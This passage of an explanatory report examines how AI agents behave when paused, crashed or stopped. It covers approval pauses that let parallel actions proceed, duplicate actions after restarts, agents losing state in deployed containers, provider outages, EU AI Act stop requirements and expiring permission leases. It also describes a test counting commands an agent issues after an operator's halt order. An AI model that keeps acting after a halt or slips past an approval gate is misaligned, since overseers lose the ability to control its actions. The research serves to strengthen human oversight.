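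Khan also found that if an agent proposes several actions in one step and one of them needs a person's approval, pausing for approval may hold back only that one. In 1,000 randomly generated workflows on LangGraph, all 577 actions scheduled alongside the approval request went ahead during the pause, so a person who then clicked "reject" was too late to prevent them. The pause did hold back all 694 actions scheduled for later.

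When real AI models chose the actions, this happened in 215 of 1,200 runs, ranging from none of 300 with a DeepSeek model to 133 of 300 with GPT-4o. Khan had chosen tasks likely to trigger the fault, and the models are now old. On an independent set of customer-service tasks, models mostly made one change at a time, a habit that avoids the problem. The frameworks don't formally guarantee that a pause will stop everything, though operators could easily assume it does. Khan's remedy, a separate gate that every action must pass through, blocked all the violations, but it doesn't protect against actions an agent can take by another route.

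Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, tested how an agent recovers from a crash. The agent's tools changed records in a test database, and Xu killed the program at chosen points, including just after a change but before the program had logged it. When simpler versions of the software restarted and tried again, they repeated the action in 117 of 200 cases. The full version never did. It gave each action a unique number so that the database could reject repeats, kept its own ledger, and checked the database after a crash to see what had happened.

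Xu then removed these protections in turn. Without the ledger and related features, all 170 changes in one test existed in the database but not in the agent's records. With the ledger but without the database query, no action happened twice, but after all 100 crashes of one kind the software couldn't determine whether its action had succeeded. The full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest. It also didn't treat an action as finished without evidence, so faults in recording that evidence left 75 of 100 cases unresolved.

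Partial success is even harder to handle. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) tests a batch of changes that appears to time out after the first half has gone through. If this happened to a batch of 1,000 records in the database move, resending the whole batch could create 500 duplicates, and skipping it would lose 500 records. The agent has to check which records arrived and send only the rest.

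### Agents in ordinary use

Those experiments used specially built test systems. *Built to Remember, Shipped to Forget* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Barrak, 2026) examined 433 open-source agent systems built with LangGraph and packaged in containers, which are isolated environments that a platform can stop and replace at any time. Of the 265 systems that needed to remember something between requests, 37 per cent would lose it in an ordinary restart. Among systems that pause for a person's decision, 41 per cent would lose the paused task.

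One cause is that two layers of software allow different amounts of time for a shutdown. LangGraph's production server gives agents up to 180 seconds to finish their work. Docker, a common container platform, by default kills a program 10 seconds after sending it a stop signal. Mastouri and colleagues could check this setting in eight deployments, and none had changed it. An agent that needed two minutes to finish safely would therefore be killed after 10 seconds, even though both products work as documented.

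Of 22 systems that created temporary computing environments or other outside resources, 14 would leave them running after a sudden kill, because they had either no clean-up code or code that ran only during an orderly shutdown. A server on a lease that must be renewed regularly would avoid this, since its provider would close it when the renewals stopped.

Mastouri and colleagues then ran 12 of the systems and interrupted them. They had predicted 16 failures from reading the code, and 14 occurred. One system kept its completed work but left the interrupted task marked "in progress" indefinitely. Others resumed by themselves between 10 and 221 seconds later and repeated the interrupted step, which could send an email or charge a card twice. The experiments covered few systems for each type of failure, so the rates from the larger survey better indicate how common these problems are.

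Even a correct stop can fail if it comes at the wrong moment. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) reports that when a run was killed just after locking a resource, but before it was ready to handle a stop signal, its command kept running and the lock stayed in place. This gap may be very short, so routine testing could easily miss the fault.

In *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), agents recovered from a brief interruption in all 72 matched comparisons if they could resume a tool call, and in none if they couldn't. This is strong evidence for giving agents a way to resume. But resuming is a backup measure, and most of these studies test whether an agent can pick up its work again. They provide much less evidence on whether the world stays safe if it never does.

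*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a test closer to an off switch. An operator orders a halt partway through a server check, and researchers count any commands the agent issues afterwards. The check only reads information, so stopping it leaves no half-finished changes. A harder test would halt the database move at every step and see whether the company still had all its records a day later. None of these experiments stopped an agent in charge of real customers' money or physical equipment.

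### When the AI service fails

Most companies rent their AI models from a few providers, so an agent can also stop because its provider has an outage. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic's Claude failed for many users, and monitoring sites logged more than 4,700 reports at the peak, according to NDTV. A startup founder admitted to having written no code by hand for two months. The founder also joked that productivity in the technology industry had fallen by 90 per cent, a figure that became a headline but was not a measurement.

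Claude had another outage on 2 June 2026. The consultancy Thoughtworks points out that such a failure slows programmers and can break customer-support systems that depend on the model. The Indian news outlet Mathrubhumi notes that when several providers have trouble at once, users have few practical alternatives.

These accounts list effects without measuring the harm. User reports are a poor substitute for measurement because, as NoCode.tech explains, they don't show how long a service was down, and a surge in demand can look like a complete failure. *When ChatGPT Is Down, So Are Our Brains* (Xu, Velez and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI failures may also affect people's thinking and judgment, beyond the loss of the tool's help. If so, staff may be least able to take over when the AI fails.

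An outage simultaneously interrupts every agent using the service, whatever step each has reached. If 10,000 agents each spend 1 per cent of their time in a state where stopping does harm, an outage would interrupt about 100 of them in that state. If staff can repair ten tasks an hour, the last would wait about ten hours, much as stopped robotaxis waited for help in San Francisco.

### What European law requires

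Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts high-risk AI systems "in a safe state". High-risk systems include some used in hiring, education and essential services. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The law firm VdA gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products or used as their safety components.

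The details will come largely from technical standards. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission has asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on subjects including human oversight. Companies that follow a suitable approved standard can be presumed to comply with the law. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a faster procedure that can skip the final formal vote.

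A draft of the oversight standard appeared in August 2026. The contents list of the German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), includes "safe state transition" among the functions that let a designated person intervene, alongside disregarding, overriding and reversing the system's output. It also includes a clause for cases in which a person can't technically intervene in real time. Under this structure, a safe halt is mainly something a person starts and the system carries out, so a sudden loss of power or of the AI provider could still prevent it.

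### When permission runs out too soon

Permissions that expire would limit much of the damage in these cases, because a forgotten password would stop working and a rented server would shut down. But a permission can also expire while an agent is doing work that people need.

Suppose an agent pays $30 refunds and could issue one every second if it malfunctioned. Its connection to the service that renews its lease drops for more than 10 seconds about 50 times a year, and for more than five minutes about twice a year. Each lapse of the lease costs $100 in staff time.

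| Lease | Cost of lapses per year | Most it could pay out after someone refuses to renew |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | $5,000 | $300 |
| 5 minutes | $200 | $9,000 |

The short lease costs $4,800 a year more in lapses but saves up to $8,700 per malfunction, so it is worthwhile if the agent malfunctions more than about once every two years. If a lapse interrupted a patient's treatment instead of a refund, it would do far more harm, and a longer lease might be safer.

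The calculation assumes that somebody notices the malfunction and refuses to renew. An agent that renews its own lease automatically will lose its permission if it crashes, but not if it keeps running and does the wrong thing. A person could approve every renewal instead, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that people who face too many requests tire of them and give broad, lasting approval, which defeats the purpose. If every agent used the same renewal service, all their permissions would lapse together when it went down.

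Withdrawing permission can hurt people who had nothing to do with the original task. Zhu and Wang describe a program that works for two customers. Shutting it down because one cancels would also stop the other's work. They propose letting the program continue only if the second customer's permission independently covers the work.

Designers can keep some leases from expiring partway through a risky step by checking beforehand that the lease will last long enough. If switching the branches to the new database takes 40 seconds, an agent with a 10-second lease should get a longer one before it starts, just as a robot should enter only positions from which it can still brake. The lease may still expire too early if the step takes longer than planned.

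What expires matters more than how long the lease lasts. In the database move, letting the permission to copy records expire would only delay the work, but letting the permission to keep the old database expire would destroy that database, which is roughly what the 2 a.m. deletion job did. The company could reverse that default by keeping the old database until someone confirms that the copy is complete. If the agent then stopped at any point, the company would pay for two servers longer than necessary but would still have its customers' records.
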